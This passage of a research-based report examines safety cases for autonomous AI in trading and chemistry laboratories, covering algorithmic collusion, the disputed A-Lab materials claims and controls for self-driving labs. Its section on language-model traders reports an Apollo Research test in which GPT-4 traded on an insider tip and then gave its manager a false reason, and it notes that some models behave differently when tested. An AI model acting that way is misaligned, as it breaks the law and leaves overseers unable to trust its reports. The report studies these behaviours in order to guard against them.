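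A bigger uncertainty is whether the result would hold outside the simulation. Real firms use different algorithms, change them often and face new competitors. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, reports that some earlier results with Q-learning disappeared when researchers added noise. It also suggests that better learners might collude less, because programs that explore more are more likely to discover that they can profit by breaking from the others.

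Newer work on shop prices suggests that more advanced algorithms can still collude. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated two competing sellers using algorithms that can choose any price rather than one from a list. High prices could emerge within 50,000 rounds. In 36 per cent of the simulations, the programs had learned to punish undercutting enough to make a one-round price cut unprofitable. At one price change a day, 50,000 rounds would take about 137 years, and the market would change greatly in that time. Programs making one decision a second would complete them in about 14 hours.

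Simulations of other kinds of trader also provide evidence. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes work by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers learned to keep a wider gap between their buying and selling prices than competition would produce. The paper's own model has a moderately large number of learning traders, rather than two or three.

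These simulations show that programs can learn to hold back together, but not that any firm's programs have done so. This would be hard to detect in a real market, because nobody knows exactly what a share's competitive price would have been. In a simulation, researchers can calculate that price and compare it with the result.

### Language models as traders

A trading program built on a language model can read news and company messages as well as prices, which gives it new ways to misbehave. In 2023, researchers at Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as a trader at an invented firm. The model was under pressure to improve poor results when a colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. Although the scenario made clear that management disapproved of insider trading, the model often bought the shares and then gave its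 manager a different reason for the trade.

The order would probably have passed a price collar and a value cap, because its price and size were normal. A firm could block such trades with a list of companies whose securities its traders may not buy or sell, but only if compliance staff knew about the tip.

GPT-4 is several generations old, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often current models would do this. A good result in the same test would not be conclusive either. In the speech *Agents of change*, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability cites evidence that some models behave differently when they are being tested (Breeden, 2026).

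Researchers have since given language models live market data. *AI-Trader* (2025) covers shares and cryptocurrencies and concludes that risk control determines how well an agent copes across markets. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) finds that ordinary language-model tests predict trading performance poorly. *When Agents Trade* (2025) compares several trading-agent designs and finds that the design affects behaviour more than the underlying model does.

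Short trials can reveal habits, such as how much risk an agent takes, but they are a poor measure of skill. Suppose an agent beats the market by 10 per cent a year on average, and its results typically vary by 20 per cent a year. Over 50 trading days it should be about 2 per cent ahead, but luck typically adds or subtracts about 9 per cent. The average gain would take around 16 years to reach twice the typical effect of luck. If 20 agents with no skill traded independently for those 50 days, the luckiest would be about 17 per cent ahead on average.

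The trials provide even less evidence about harm. If a severe disruption happens once in 1,000 trading days, a 50-day trial has about a 5 per cent chance of including one. Simulated orders also do not move real prices, so a trial that uses them cannot show what would happen if many firms followed the same agent.

### Controls above the firm

Exchanges and regulators can limit harm that no single firm would notice or prevent. Circuit breakers, for example, halt trading after a large fall. American exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 drops 7 per cent below the previous day's close, except near the end of the day, with further halts at 13 and 20 per cent. In May 2010, the main indices were already down more than 4 per cent when they dropped another 5 or 6 per cent, a fall that would trigger a halt today.

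Within weeks of the crash, the SEC began working with exchanges on trading pauses for individual shares, which were later replaced by price bands. The bands prevent most large companies' shares from trading more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band, trading in that share pauses. With Accenture's average at $39.98, the lowest possible trade would have been about $38.

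A market-wide pause stops everyone at once and gives buyers time to return, whereas in the 2010 flash crash firms dropped out one by one while trading continued. But a pause can prevent people from selling when they need to, and traders who expect one may rush to sell before it begins.

Surveillance means searching trading records for signs of abuse. CME's records identify the buyer and seller in every trade, which gives regulators an advantage over other traders, who see only prices and quantities. Spoofing leaves cancelled orders in the records, but programs that have learned to trade less aggressively might leave only ordinary trades, with no messages for regulators to find. These programs would not trigger a circuit breaker either, because they make prices respond too little to information.

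### Many programs with the same reaction

Regulators are now asking what happens if many AI traders react to the same event in the same way. Suppose 20 firms each have a program that sells $50 million of shares after a 3 per cent fall, and each sale lowers the market by another 0.2 per cent. Any firm that tests its program alone will find the effect tolerable, but the 20 programs together turn a 3 per cent fall into a 7 per cent one. If the firms had spread their triggers evenly between 3 and 10 per cent, the selling would stop after the first sale, because the market would have fallen 3.2 per cent and the next trigger would be at about 3.4.

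The 2026 survey warns that agents running the same underlying model may make the same errors. *When Agents Trade* found that an agent's design mattered more than its model, which gives some reason to expect more variety. However, firms may copy one another's designs, and agents that behave differently on normal days could still react alike in a panic.

According to Breeden, trading firms so far mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. But the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee expects the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly" (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which agent features lead to herding. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected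 a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

Breeden raises the possibility of a kill switch that could limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also suggests exploring whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. The second idea looks harder to enforce, because a regulator can see whether trading has stopped but would struggle to check how much weight a learned program gives to market stability.

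International bodies are at an earlier stage. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, consulted on sound practices for adopting AI, and the G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central bankers to discuss its risks.

### Why no single firm's safety case covers this

In 2010, Waddell & Reed could have written a sound safety case claiming that its program would sell no more than 75,000 contracts and then stop. A share-trading firm could have shown that its own program would pause when prices moved too far. All these claims could have been true on 6 May, and the crash would still have happened.

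Neither firm could have supported a claim that its program would not disrupt the market, because that depended on what other traders' programs did. A firm does not know its competitors' algorithms and usually cannot tell which of them it is trading with. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warns that firms' collective behaviour can threaten financial stability even when each firm manages its own risks well.

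A firm could still make narrower claims about its own contribution by showing that its program slows down when prices fall, ignores volume that comes from rapid reselling, and never fills more than a set share of the buy orders waiting in the market. The program of 6 May would not have met these conditions, but 20 moderate programs could each meet them and still all sell together.

An exchange is better placed to make claims about its whole market, because it processes every order there. It can test its trading pauses and price bands against a simulated rush of sellers. But in the 2010 flash crash, falling prices spread within minutes from futures in Chicago to shares on other exchanges, so a claim about the financial system would need evidence from several markets and from the firms that trade across them. Only regulators can require all these markets and firms to provide that evidence.

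## The A-Lab and its disputed new materials

At the A-Lab in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, California, robots make inorganic powders and software decides what to try next. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. Other chemists soon disputed whether any of the 41 were new. More than two years after publication, the team lowered the count to 36 of 57 and removed the word "novel" from the paper's title.

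Knight Capital's staff saw unwanted positions building up as soon as the market opened, but a wrong result in chemistry can go unnoticed for years because it looks like a success until someone re-examines the data.

### From a database to a powder

The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describes how the team chose its targets. They started with the Materials Project, a database of crystal structures with calculated properties. They kept structures that should be stable, or nearly so, and that had no match in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of known crystals. They discarded toxic, radioactive and very rare elements, along with compositions that appeared in a handbook or in a collection of recipes from about 24,000 papers. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 should survive in air. The team picked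 the final targets from these based on which ingredients were easy to get.

For each target, a model trained on published procedures generated up to five recipes by finding similar materials and adapting their ingredients. A second model set the baking temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, baked them for four hours and ground the product for X-ray diffraction.

A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, producing a pattern of peaks whose positions and heights depend on how its atoms are arranged. A neural network compared the measured pattern with simulated ones for the target and for known compounds of the same elements. Another program then calculated the share of each compound in the powder by adjusting a model of the mixture until its calculated pattern fitted the measured one, a procedure called Rietveld refinement.

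If the target made up more than half of the powder by weight, the A-Lab stopped working on it. Otherwise, an algorithm searched for a better route. In early attempts at a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉, the ingredients turned into two intermediate compounds that would release very little energy by reacting further. The algorithm found ingredients that reacted by a different route, and the yield reached 75 per cent.

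### What the critics found

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised objections online soon after publication. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton on a fuller analysis, according to Chemistry World (2024). Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), covers 43 compounds: the original 41 and two that the A-Lab team later made by reheating samples themselves.

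The A-Lab team had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes and seven as partial ones, in which the target made up less than half of the powder. Leeman and colleagues found four kinds of error among the 36:

| Error | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to identify the compound | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is known | 24 |
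| The compound was already in the literature | 3 |

Many compounds had more than one error, and only one of the 36 had none.

The most common error concerns the difference between ordered and disordered crystals. In an ordered crystal, two metals might alternate like the black and white squares of a chessboard. In a disordered one, the same metals are arranged randomly across the same positions. The usual calculations require a whole atom of a definite element in each position, so they cannot easily represent disorder. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, so if chemists have already made a disordered compound, its ordered counterpart can appear in the database as a new material.

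Leeman and colleagues accepted that the A-Lab team had made three compounds as predicted, but all three had already been reported. They concluded that the work had produced no new materials.

For one of the three, CaFe₂P₂O₉, that conclusion depends on the date. This compound is the only one in which the critics found no error. Szymanski and colleagues note in their supplement that the paper describing it as a natural mineral came out after they had submitted their own. It was no longer new when *Nature* published the A-Lab's result, but it may have been new when the robots made it.

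The critics' fits also have limits. The critics reconstructed the measurements from published graphs, which lost some detail, and did not refit every compound. They argued that whoever claims a discovery must prove it. That is the right standard for a claim of novelty, but it means some of the 43 are unproven rather than shown to be wrong.

### One compound, made twice

One of the A-Lab's full successes was an oxide of tin, antimony and lead, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃. Halving every number in the formula gives SnSbPb₂O₆.₅, a compound that chemists described in 1986. Tin and antimony share the same positions at random in that compound, whereas each has its own positions in the predicted structure.

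The target passed the novelty filter because its database entry described an ordered structure, while the known compound was disordered. The robots then made a powder, and the software matched its X-ray diffraction pattern to the target.

The known compound would also have fitted the data. X-rays scatter from electrons, and the tin and antimony ions in this oxide have 46 electrons each, so swapping them barely changes the pattern. Leeman and colleagues calculated the two patterns and found them almost identical. They then fitted the A-Lab's measurements with the 1986 compound and some leftover tin oxide, so a new material was not needed to explain the data.

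In another case, X-rays could distinguish an ordered oxide of zinc, nickel and antimony from a disordered one, because nickel and antimony scatter X-rays very differently. The ordered compound should have produced a strong peak at 17.9 degrees, but the measured pattern lacked it. The structure file that the A-Lab team published for this compound has nickel and antimony mixed at random, as in a compound known since 2003. The team said it tried disordered versions by hand when the automated fit was poor, so people as well as software contributed to the false claims of novelty.

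### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he posted more data to show that the lab had made the compounds. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

*Nature* published a correction on 19 January 2026, according to *Jiritsuteki kagaku hakken no jidai* (2026), a Japanese book on autonomous science. In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues say they meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive. The reported success rate fell from 71 to 63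 per cent. The summary line above the article on PubMed Central still describes 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

As with Waymo's human benchmark, much of the dispute is about what to compare. The correction's total is 36 and the critique's is three, partly because they count different things. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made if the powder contains either the ordered version or a partly disordered one. Leeman and colleagues reject this because the two versions can differ in their magnetic and electrical properties.

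Leeman and colleagues also dispute what some of the powders contained. The A-Lab team classed an oxide of barium, zirconium and tin as a full success. Leeman and colleagues fitted its diffraction pattern with four known compounds, two of which were leftover ingredients. The disordered version of the target made up only 21 per cent of the powder.

The corrected total of 36 also includes some targets that fell short of the A-Lab's 50 per cent mark, unless the re-analysis changed their estimated amounts. The original 41 included seven such partial successes, and three of these would remain even if all four inconclusive compounds came from the seven.

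### A pass mark for the wrong question

The A-Lab's objective was to make each target with a high yield. The failure was in the evaluation criterion, which tested whether the diffraction pattern fitted the target and whether the target made up most of the powder, but not whether a known compound fitted the pattern equally well. The team had checked for novelty earlier, using a database search that could not recognise disordered versions of the targets. Neither paper describes a broken safety constraint.

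The automated refinement also relied on a number that is a poor guide to the deciding details. Chemists call it R_wp:

R_wp = √( Σ w × (y − m)² / Σ w × y² )

Here y is the measured X-ray count at each angle, m is the model's count, and w is a weight, usually 1/y. A lower value means a closer fit. The sum covers the whole pattern, so one small peak has little effect on it, even if that peak distinguishes an ordered crystal from a disordered one.

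Suppose a model fits a 90-degree scan with an R_wp of 8 per cent, and the scan's average count is twice the background. Adding a false ordering peak to the model, as tall as the background and 0.2 degrees wide, would raise R_wp only to about 8.7 per cent. That value would not look suspicious, because two earlier studies that the A-Lab team cites had values of about 12 and 13 per cent.

The team trained the refinement program on eight patterns, all from samples of a single compound, and rewarded it for lowering R_wp. They then tested it on three mixtures of two simple compounds, and it estimated the proportions reasonably accurately. This is weak evidence that the program would work on 57 targets made from 33 elements.

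A rough score can be useful for choosing the next experiment, since a mistake may waste only another day in the furnace, but a claim of discovery needs a stricter test. The A-Lab stopped working on a target once the score passed 50 per cent, so if the software misidentified a known disordered compound as the target, the lab also stopped looking for the ordered one.

### What better checks would have cost

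Several checks could have caught these errors. The costs below are rough estimates.

| Check | What it could have caught | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Search the literature for each composition, including disordered versions | Targets that chemists had already made | A few hours per target |
| Simulate the ordered and disordered patterns before the experiment | Targets that X-rays cannot distinguish from a known compound | Minutes of computing |
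| Fit known compounds to the measured pattern | Mixtures of known compounds and leftover ingredients | Up to half a day of expert time per sample |
| Measure which elements are in individual grains | A metal that never entered the crystal | An hour or two with an electron microscope |
| Use neutrons instead of X-rays | Disorder among some metals that X-rays cannot distinguish | A visit to a reactor or accelerator, often after months of waiting |

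The literature search would have been the most valuable step, and Szymanski and colleagues could have done it before synthesizing anything. Their corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or a closely related composition for 36 of the 40 compounds still in dispute after the correction.

Simulation would have improved some of the measurements. For an oxide of magnesium, vanadium and copper, the peak that distinguishes the ordered version lies at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10. If the instrument allowed it, starting at 9 degrees would have added about five seconds to an eight-minute scan.

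At half a day each, checking the 40 successful compounds by hand would have taken one expert 20 working days, longer than the robots' whole run. Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* gives the A-Lab's capacity as up to 200 samples a day, far more than a few experts could check. But experts need to check only the results that the team intends to publish as discoveries, not every failed recipe.

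### How laboratories check results now

The A-Lab team's re-analysis is a well-documented example of this kind of checking. For each reported success, they looked for known compounds that could explain the peaks in the original diffraction pattern, and compared how well any such compounds and the target fitted it. They also searched experimental databases for impurities that the software had missed. If they suspected that a crystal contained a mixture of metals, they estimated its composition from the spacing of its atoms. They counted a success only if they could not fit the pattern satisfactorily without the target.

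They published the best fits, and *Nature* had reviewers assess the new analysis. The analysis is much closer to the test Leeman and colleagues wanted, but it still relies on the original X-ray data, so it cannot settle cases like tin and antimony, where the two structures give almost the same pattern.

People still have to verify and interpret results at the A-Lab, according to *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (Scientific American, July 2026). The lab is installing a furnace system that will track reactions as they happen. This should provide more evidence about how a product formed, but it will not show whether someone else made it first.

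Other laboratories use automated checks earlier in the process. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a program called AutoLabs turns a researcher's goals into instructions for a robot and checks its own work for errors. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the program still needs an expert. These checks can prevent a wasted experiment, but they can't identify the powder that an experiment produces.

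Validation is easier when the result is a quantity that another laboratory can measure. The company Ginkgo Bioworks connected an OpenAI agent to its robots and had it look for cheaper ways to make protein without living cells. After more than 36,000 different reactions, the team reported in a preprint that costs were 40 per cent below a published benchmark. Another laboratory could test that claim without repeating all the reactions, by making the protein with the winning and benchmark recipes and comparing yields and ingredient costs.

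## Keeping people and equipment safe when software runs the laboratory

The dispute over the A-Lab was about wrong results, but a self-driving laboratory can also burn someone, burst a vessel or fill a room with toxic gas. Hotter and more concentrated mixtures often react faster, so software that optimises for speed or yield tends to move towards dangerous conditions. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), a perspective article, compares these laboratories with driverless cars and warns of accidents ranging "from near-misses to catastrophic failures".

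### A control at each stage

A laboratory can use five safeguards to prevent accidents. It can limit the search space, the set of experiments the software may propose. It can check each protocol, the list of steps for the machines, before the run. Hardware interlocks, such as relief valves and cut-off switches, work regardless of what the software does. A person can approve or refuse a run, and an emergency stop can end one that is going wrong.

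| Hazard | Search space | Protocol check | Hardware interlock | Human approval | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible reagents | Stock only one of the pair | Reject recipes and waste that mix them | Separate pumps and waste lines | A chemist reviews each new reagent | Stop the pumps |
| Runaway reaction | Cap the reactive ingredient | Compare the heat released with the cooling | Switch that cuts the heater and the feed | A chemist reviews each new type of reaction | Keep cooling, and quench |
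| High pressure | Cap the temperature | Predict the peak pressure | Relief valve | An engineer reviews runs near the limit | Vent the gas safely |
| Robot collision | Fix where equipment may stand | Simulate the arm's path | Light curtain that cuts the arm's power | Staff approve layout changes | Cut the arm's power |
| Misuse to make a dangerous agent | Keep the necessary materials out of stock | Screen requests | Locked storage | Staff check who is asking and why | Halt the run and secure the product |

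Two recipes can each be harmless on their own but produce wastes that react when a robot empties them into the same container. Checking recipes one at a time will miss this danger.

Cutting the power is the right way to stop a robot arm in an emergency, but a reactor still needs cooling and stirring. A single button that switches off the whole bench could therefore cause a runaway reaction.

Some processes are too fast for anyone to stop by hand. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, gives the example of flash Joule heating, which passes 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. Only automatic hardware and limits set beforehand can protect people and equipment in time.

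### Limits that engineers can write in advance

Chemists often know some of the limits before the first experiment. The software then has to solve this problem:

maximise f(x), subject to g₁(x) ≤ 0, g₂(x) ≤ 0, and so on

Here x is a recipe, f(x) is its yield, and each g is a safety rule. For example, a ceiling of 120°C becomes g(x) = temperature − 120. The software can evaluate these rules without running an experiment, so it can discard forbidden recipes beforehand.

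A more useful rule limits how hot a mixture could get if all cooling failed. Its temperature would rise by

ΔT = q × n / C

where q is the heat released per mole of the reactive ingredient, n is the number of moles, and C is the heat needed to warm the vessel's contents by one degree. Suppose, with invented figures, that the reaction releases 100 kilojoules per mole, C is 1 kilojoule per degree, and the solvent boils at 100°C. Half a mole would then raise the temperature by 50 degrees. Starting from 40°C, the mixture would reach 90°C, which is acceptable. Starting from 60°C, it would boil. Separate ceilings of 60°C and half a mole would let this second recipe through, but a rule on the final temperature rejects it.

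*Safe-SDL* recommends limits of this kind because they hold even when the cooling system fails. Someone still has to measure q, and the rule is wrong if the heat triggers a second reaction that it doesn't account for.

### Limits that the software has to learn

When a reaction is new, it may not be known how the pressure depends on temperature until the laboratory has tried it. In that case, the software can learn the limit during the experiments, using a method called safe Bayesian optimisation.

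In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, the software fits a statistical model to the results so far. For each untried recipe the model gives a prediction and an uncertainty, and the software uses both to choose the next experiment. The safe version adds a second model, for the hazard, and allows an experiment only if a pessimistic prediction stays within the limit:

μ(x) + β × σ(x) ≤ P

Here μ is the predicted pressure, σ is the model's standard deviation, P is the pressure limit, and β sets how cautious the search is. The left-hand side is the upper confidence bound.

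In this invented example, the pressure limit is 5 bar and β is 3. The laboratory has run the reaction at 60, 70 and 80°C without trouble, and the yield has risen with temperature.

| Hottest run so far | Proposed temperature | Predicted pressure (bar) | Upper bound (bar) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80°C | 90°C | 3.6 ± 0.4 | 4.8 | Run |
| 80°C | 100°C | 4.5 ± 1.0 | 7.5 | Refuse |
| 90°C | 95°C | 4.2 ± 0.2 | 4.8 | Run |
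| 90°C | 100°C | 4.8 ± 0.4 | 6.0 | Refuse |
| 95°C | 100°C | 4.9 ± 0.1 | 5.2 | Refuse |

Each run reduces the uncertainty at nearby temperatures, so the software reaches 95°C in two steps. It never tries 100°C, although the predicted pressure there was always below the limit. Software that relied on the prediction alone would have tried 100°C right after the run at 80°C.

The method is safe only if the pressure changes as smoothly with temperature as the model assumes, so that a result at 90°C is a good guide to 95°C. Suppose an ingredient starts to decompose at 93°C and gives off gas. The first four runs would show no sign of this, and the run at 95°C could burst the vessel despite the predicted upper bound of 4.8 bar.

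Engineers therefore need separate evidence that the pressure changes smoothly. They can heat a few milligrams of the mixture in a calorimeter, well past the planned range, and watch for a second release of heat. Even with this evidence, they need a relief valve.

Even if the assumption holds, the risk accumulates over many runs. With β at 3 and normally distributed errors, a run whose upper bound is exactly at the limit has about a 1 in 740 chance of exceeding it. Over a hundred such runs with independent errors, the chance that at least one exceeds the limit is about 13 per cent. Raising β reduces the risk, but the search then takes smaller steps and may never reach a good recipe that lies beyond a risky region.

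### What Safe-SDL proposes and what it has shown

*Safe-SDL* combines several of these controls in one design for laboratories where a language model plans the experiments. The plan goes to a safety kernel, a small program that engineers can verify much more thoroughly than they can verify the language model. The kernel logs the request, reserves the equipment, reads the sensors, simulates the whole operation, and checks the result against the limits. The machines start only if every step succeeds.

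Another filter works during the run. It uses a control barrier function, h, which measures the remaining safety margin, and requires that

dh/dt ≥ −γ × h

The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink. For a ceiling of 100°C, h could be 100 minus the temperature. If γ is 0.1 per minute, the mixture may warm by 1 degree a minute at 90°C but by only 0.2 at 98°C. If the planner calls for heating at 3 degrees a minute at 90°C, the filter reduces this to 1.

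This works only while the equipment can control the temperature, which *Safe-SDL* states as an assumption. During a runaway reaction, even full cooling cannot satisfy the formula. An earlier control has to prevent this, for example by limiting how fast a pump adds the reactive ingredient.

In the main example in *Safe-SDL*, a planner calls for a catalyst to be added in a single dose, and the simulation predicts that the temperature will jump to 300°C. The kernel blocks the step, and the planner instead has the catalyst added in drops over 30 minutes. The paper presents this as a documented intervention but does not give the reaction, the laboratory or the date, so readers cannot check it.

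*Safe-SDL* reports no trial of the complete design and leaves deployment results to future versions. It cites existing systems as evidence, including *UniLabOS* (2025), an operating system for automated laboratories. *UniLabOS* reports demonstrations in four real settings, including a liquid-handling workstation and an organic synthesis platform. The software can simulate commands before sending them to check for robot collisions and protocol breaches, which supports part of the *Safe-SDL* proposal.

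*Safe-SDL* and *UniLabOS* use the abbreviation CRUTD for different things. In *Safe-SDL* it stands for create, read, undergo, test and do, the steps of the safety check. In *UniLabOS* it stands for create, read, update, transfer and delete, operations that keep the digital inventory in line with the real bottles. An accurate inventory prevents some accidents, but it does not show whether a reaction is safe. DP Technology and several Chinese institutions contributed to both papers, so *UniLabOS* is not fully independent support for *Safe-SDL*.

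*UniLabOS* keeps executing queued tasks when the cloud connection fails. This avoids abandoning a reaction halfway, but a remote supervisor's stop order might not arrive, so the laboratory also needs a stop button on site.

The simulation and the test of its results both depend on the same model of the reaction, and the barrier function may too. If that model omits a side reaction, a dangerous recipe can pass all three, even though *Safe-SDL* claims that no single failure can cause harm without getting through several independent layers. A relief valve avoids this weakness because it responds to the actual pressure.

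The paper also suggests giving a system more autonomy after a run without incidents, "typically hundreds of successful operations". By the formula used earlier for deaths and road closures, 300 operations without an incident give 95 per cent confidence only that the incident rate is below one in 100. That may be enough assurance when the risk is a spilled sample, but not when it is an explosion.

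### How well models recognise laboratory hazards

*Safe-SDL* argues that laboratories need these controls because language models do not recognise hazards reliably. Its main evidence comes from *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written laboratory scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered about 87 per cent of the text-only questions correctly. The scenarios were harder because the models had to name the hazards themselves. The best score on that task was 68 per cent, from the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

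GPT-4o-mini led partly because it gave long answers, and a model that lists more hazards is more likely to include the expected ones. When Zhou and colleagues fixed the number of hazards per answer, GPT-4o did better. On average, the models covered 70 per cent of the most common hazards but only 53 per cent of the dangers from operating equipment improperly, which matter most when software runs the machines.

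*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 164 tasks for a laboratory robot, with pictures from cameras on its head, torso and wrists. The models had to identify what was unsafe, explain the danger and write a plan. In the most dangerous tasks, the right plan was to stop and alert someone, or to refuse. The table shows the results for humans and four models.

| | Multiple-choice questions (%) | Overall safety score | High-risk tasks judged correctly (%) |
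|---|---|---|---|
| People with relevant training | 92.0 | 87.3 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 67.1 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 77.1 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 | 72.1 |
| o3 | 78.5 | 48.5 | 54.3 |

The overall score averages ten measures, so a model can make up for a missed danger with a well-written plan. GPT-5.2 had the highest score but underestimated the danger in about a third of the high-risk tasks. Gemini-3-Pro did better on these tasks, but judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 70 of them. The difference between the two models would then be seven tasks, which could easily be due to chance. The gap between the models and people is much too large to be due to chance.

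Part of the problem was that the models paid too little visual attention to transparent glassware, which is a serious weakness in a chemistry laboratory. The team also tested two of the models without explicit safety rules in their instructions, and both did substantially worse than with the rules.

GPT-5.2 helped write the tasks, and GPT-4o graded some of the answers. The plans seem to have been graded generously. GPT-4o's own plans scored 78 out of 100, but only 33 per cent matched what the experts would have done. No robot carried out any of the plans. Neither benchmark covers the newest models, which may do better.

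These results are a reason to use a model only as an extra check that can refuse a run but never authorise one, like a camera that can stop a warehouse robot but not override the robot's scanner. They show that a laboratory needs other controls, but they don't show that the controls in *Safe-SDL* work.

### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's cloud laboratory

Ginkgo Bioworks and OpenAI used GPT-5, a general-purpose model, to look for a cheaper way to make protein with cell extract. GPT-5 designed experiments for a cloud laboratory, which people or software can operate remotely, but the companies gave it only a narrow set of choices. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes who made which decisions.

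| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Ingredients and amounts in each recipe | GPT-5, from a list that staff had stocked |
| Additions to the list | GPT-5 made suggestions and staff bought those that were available |
| The protein, and the DNA that encodes it | Staff |
| Instruments and the order of steps | Staff |
| Interpretation of results and plans for the next round | GPT-5 |

Each recipe had a volume of 20 microlitres, less than half a drop, and fixed ingredients normally took up 9 microlitres. Before a run, a program checked that each plate of recipes had the right layout, controls and number of repeats, and that every ingredient was in stock and within its permitted volume. Some designs failed, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as needed.

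Two of the 480 plates in the paper's main count still had serious design flaws, which the team discovered only after running the plates. In one, GPT-5 had changed the amount of a required buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the total exceeded 20 microlitres. The team then added a rule against this. In the other, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, and the wells received only two sugars. This mistake only wasted a plate, but a similar one in a large reactor could leave out the solvent that absorbs the heat.

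Besides loading the machines, people reformulated ingredients that the robots had trouble dispensing, improved the cell extract and the DNA, and monitored the equipment remotely. Staff controlled the list of ingredients and the protocols but did not approve every recipe. At one minute each, approving all 36,000 would have taken a chemist 15 working weeks.

The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, against $698 for the published benchmark, and produced 27 per cent more protein per litre. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to GPT-5. Before the fourth of the six rounds, staff improved the materials and gave the model internet access and the paper containing the benchmark recipe. Neither chemists nor a conventional optimiser ran a parallel search for comparison. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) also acknowledges that the result covers one protein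 and one production system.

Smith and colleagues say the checking program tested whether designs were scientifically valid and physically possible. They do not mention a check for hazards in the paper's main text. The menu made such a check less necessary, because GPT-5 was mixing tiny volumes, mostly incubated at 30°C, to make a common fluorescent protein. A laboratory that gave the same model litre-sized vessels, more reactive ingredients or a free choice of DNA would need a new safety argument, even if it kept the same checking program.

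### Screening for misuse

Controls against accidents do little to stop someone who wants to make a dangerous product, because the procedure may be safe for the laboratory that runs it. Screening has to cover the customer and the purpose as well as the procedure.

Companies that make DNA to order commonly compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Cloud laboratories can screen experiments similarly. *Safe-SDL* cites Emerald Cloud Lab, which verifies its users and checks commands against authorised types of experiment. It also cites ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that compares requests with lists of controlled chemicals, including ingredients for weapons, before planning anything.

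A list of forbidden items cannot include a danger that nobody has identified yet, and a customer could divide a project among several laboratories so that none recognises its purpose. A list of permitted materials is stricter, and *Safe-SDL* recommends enforcing one in the safety kernel, where it would still apply if someone tricked the language model into cooperating. However, researchers must then wait for approval whenever they need something new.

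OpenAI says the Ginkgo results may have implications for biosecurity, which it assesses and mitigates through its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does not explain in the announcement how it or Ginkgo screened the experiments, so outsiders cannot judge whether the screening would have stopped a malicious user.

### Accidents without a public count

There is much less published evidence on accidents in self-driving laboratories than on accidents involving driverless cars. *Safe-SDL* lists overheated reactions, robot collisions, mix-ups between materials and lapses in biological containment, but gives no dates, places or sources.

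It describes in more detail another case, in which an AI-directed synthesis produced an unwanted compound with the same mass as the intended one. The instrument that checked the product could not tell the two apart, so the software continued to the next steps, which produced a complex mixture. The harm was mainly scientific, as at the A-Lab, but software that misidentifies a flask's contents cannot reliably determine what is safe to add.

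Zhou and colleagues cite 57 deaths and 227 serious injuries from accidental chemical releases in the United States between April 2020 and July 2024. These figures do not separate out self-driving laboratories, so they cannot be used to judge whether automation makes chemistry safer.

*Safe-SDL* calls for an international reporting system like the one in aviation. Without a public register, a laboratory cannot put much weight on the absence of known accidents elsewhere. Suppose 50 laboratories run for 2,000 hours each and report no accidents. If they would have reported every accident, outsiders can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about one in 33,000 hours. If they report only a tenth of accidents, that limit rises to about one in 3,300 hours, and if the share reported is unknown, outsiders cannot calculate a limit.

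A laboratory can still collect its own evidence by recording how often its interlocks act. Each time high pressure opens a relief valve, the limits on the search and the protocol check have both failed to prevent that pressure, even if nobody is hurt. Sharing these near misses would help other laboratories too. If one found that a mixture starts to decompose at 93°C, the others could add that limit before their software tried 95°C.

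## What the safety case for a general-purpose agent has to argue

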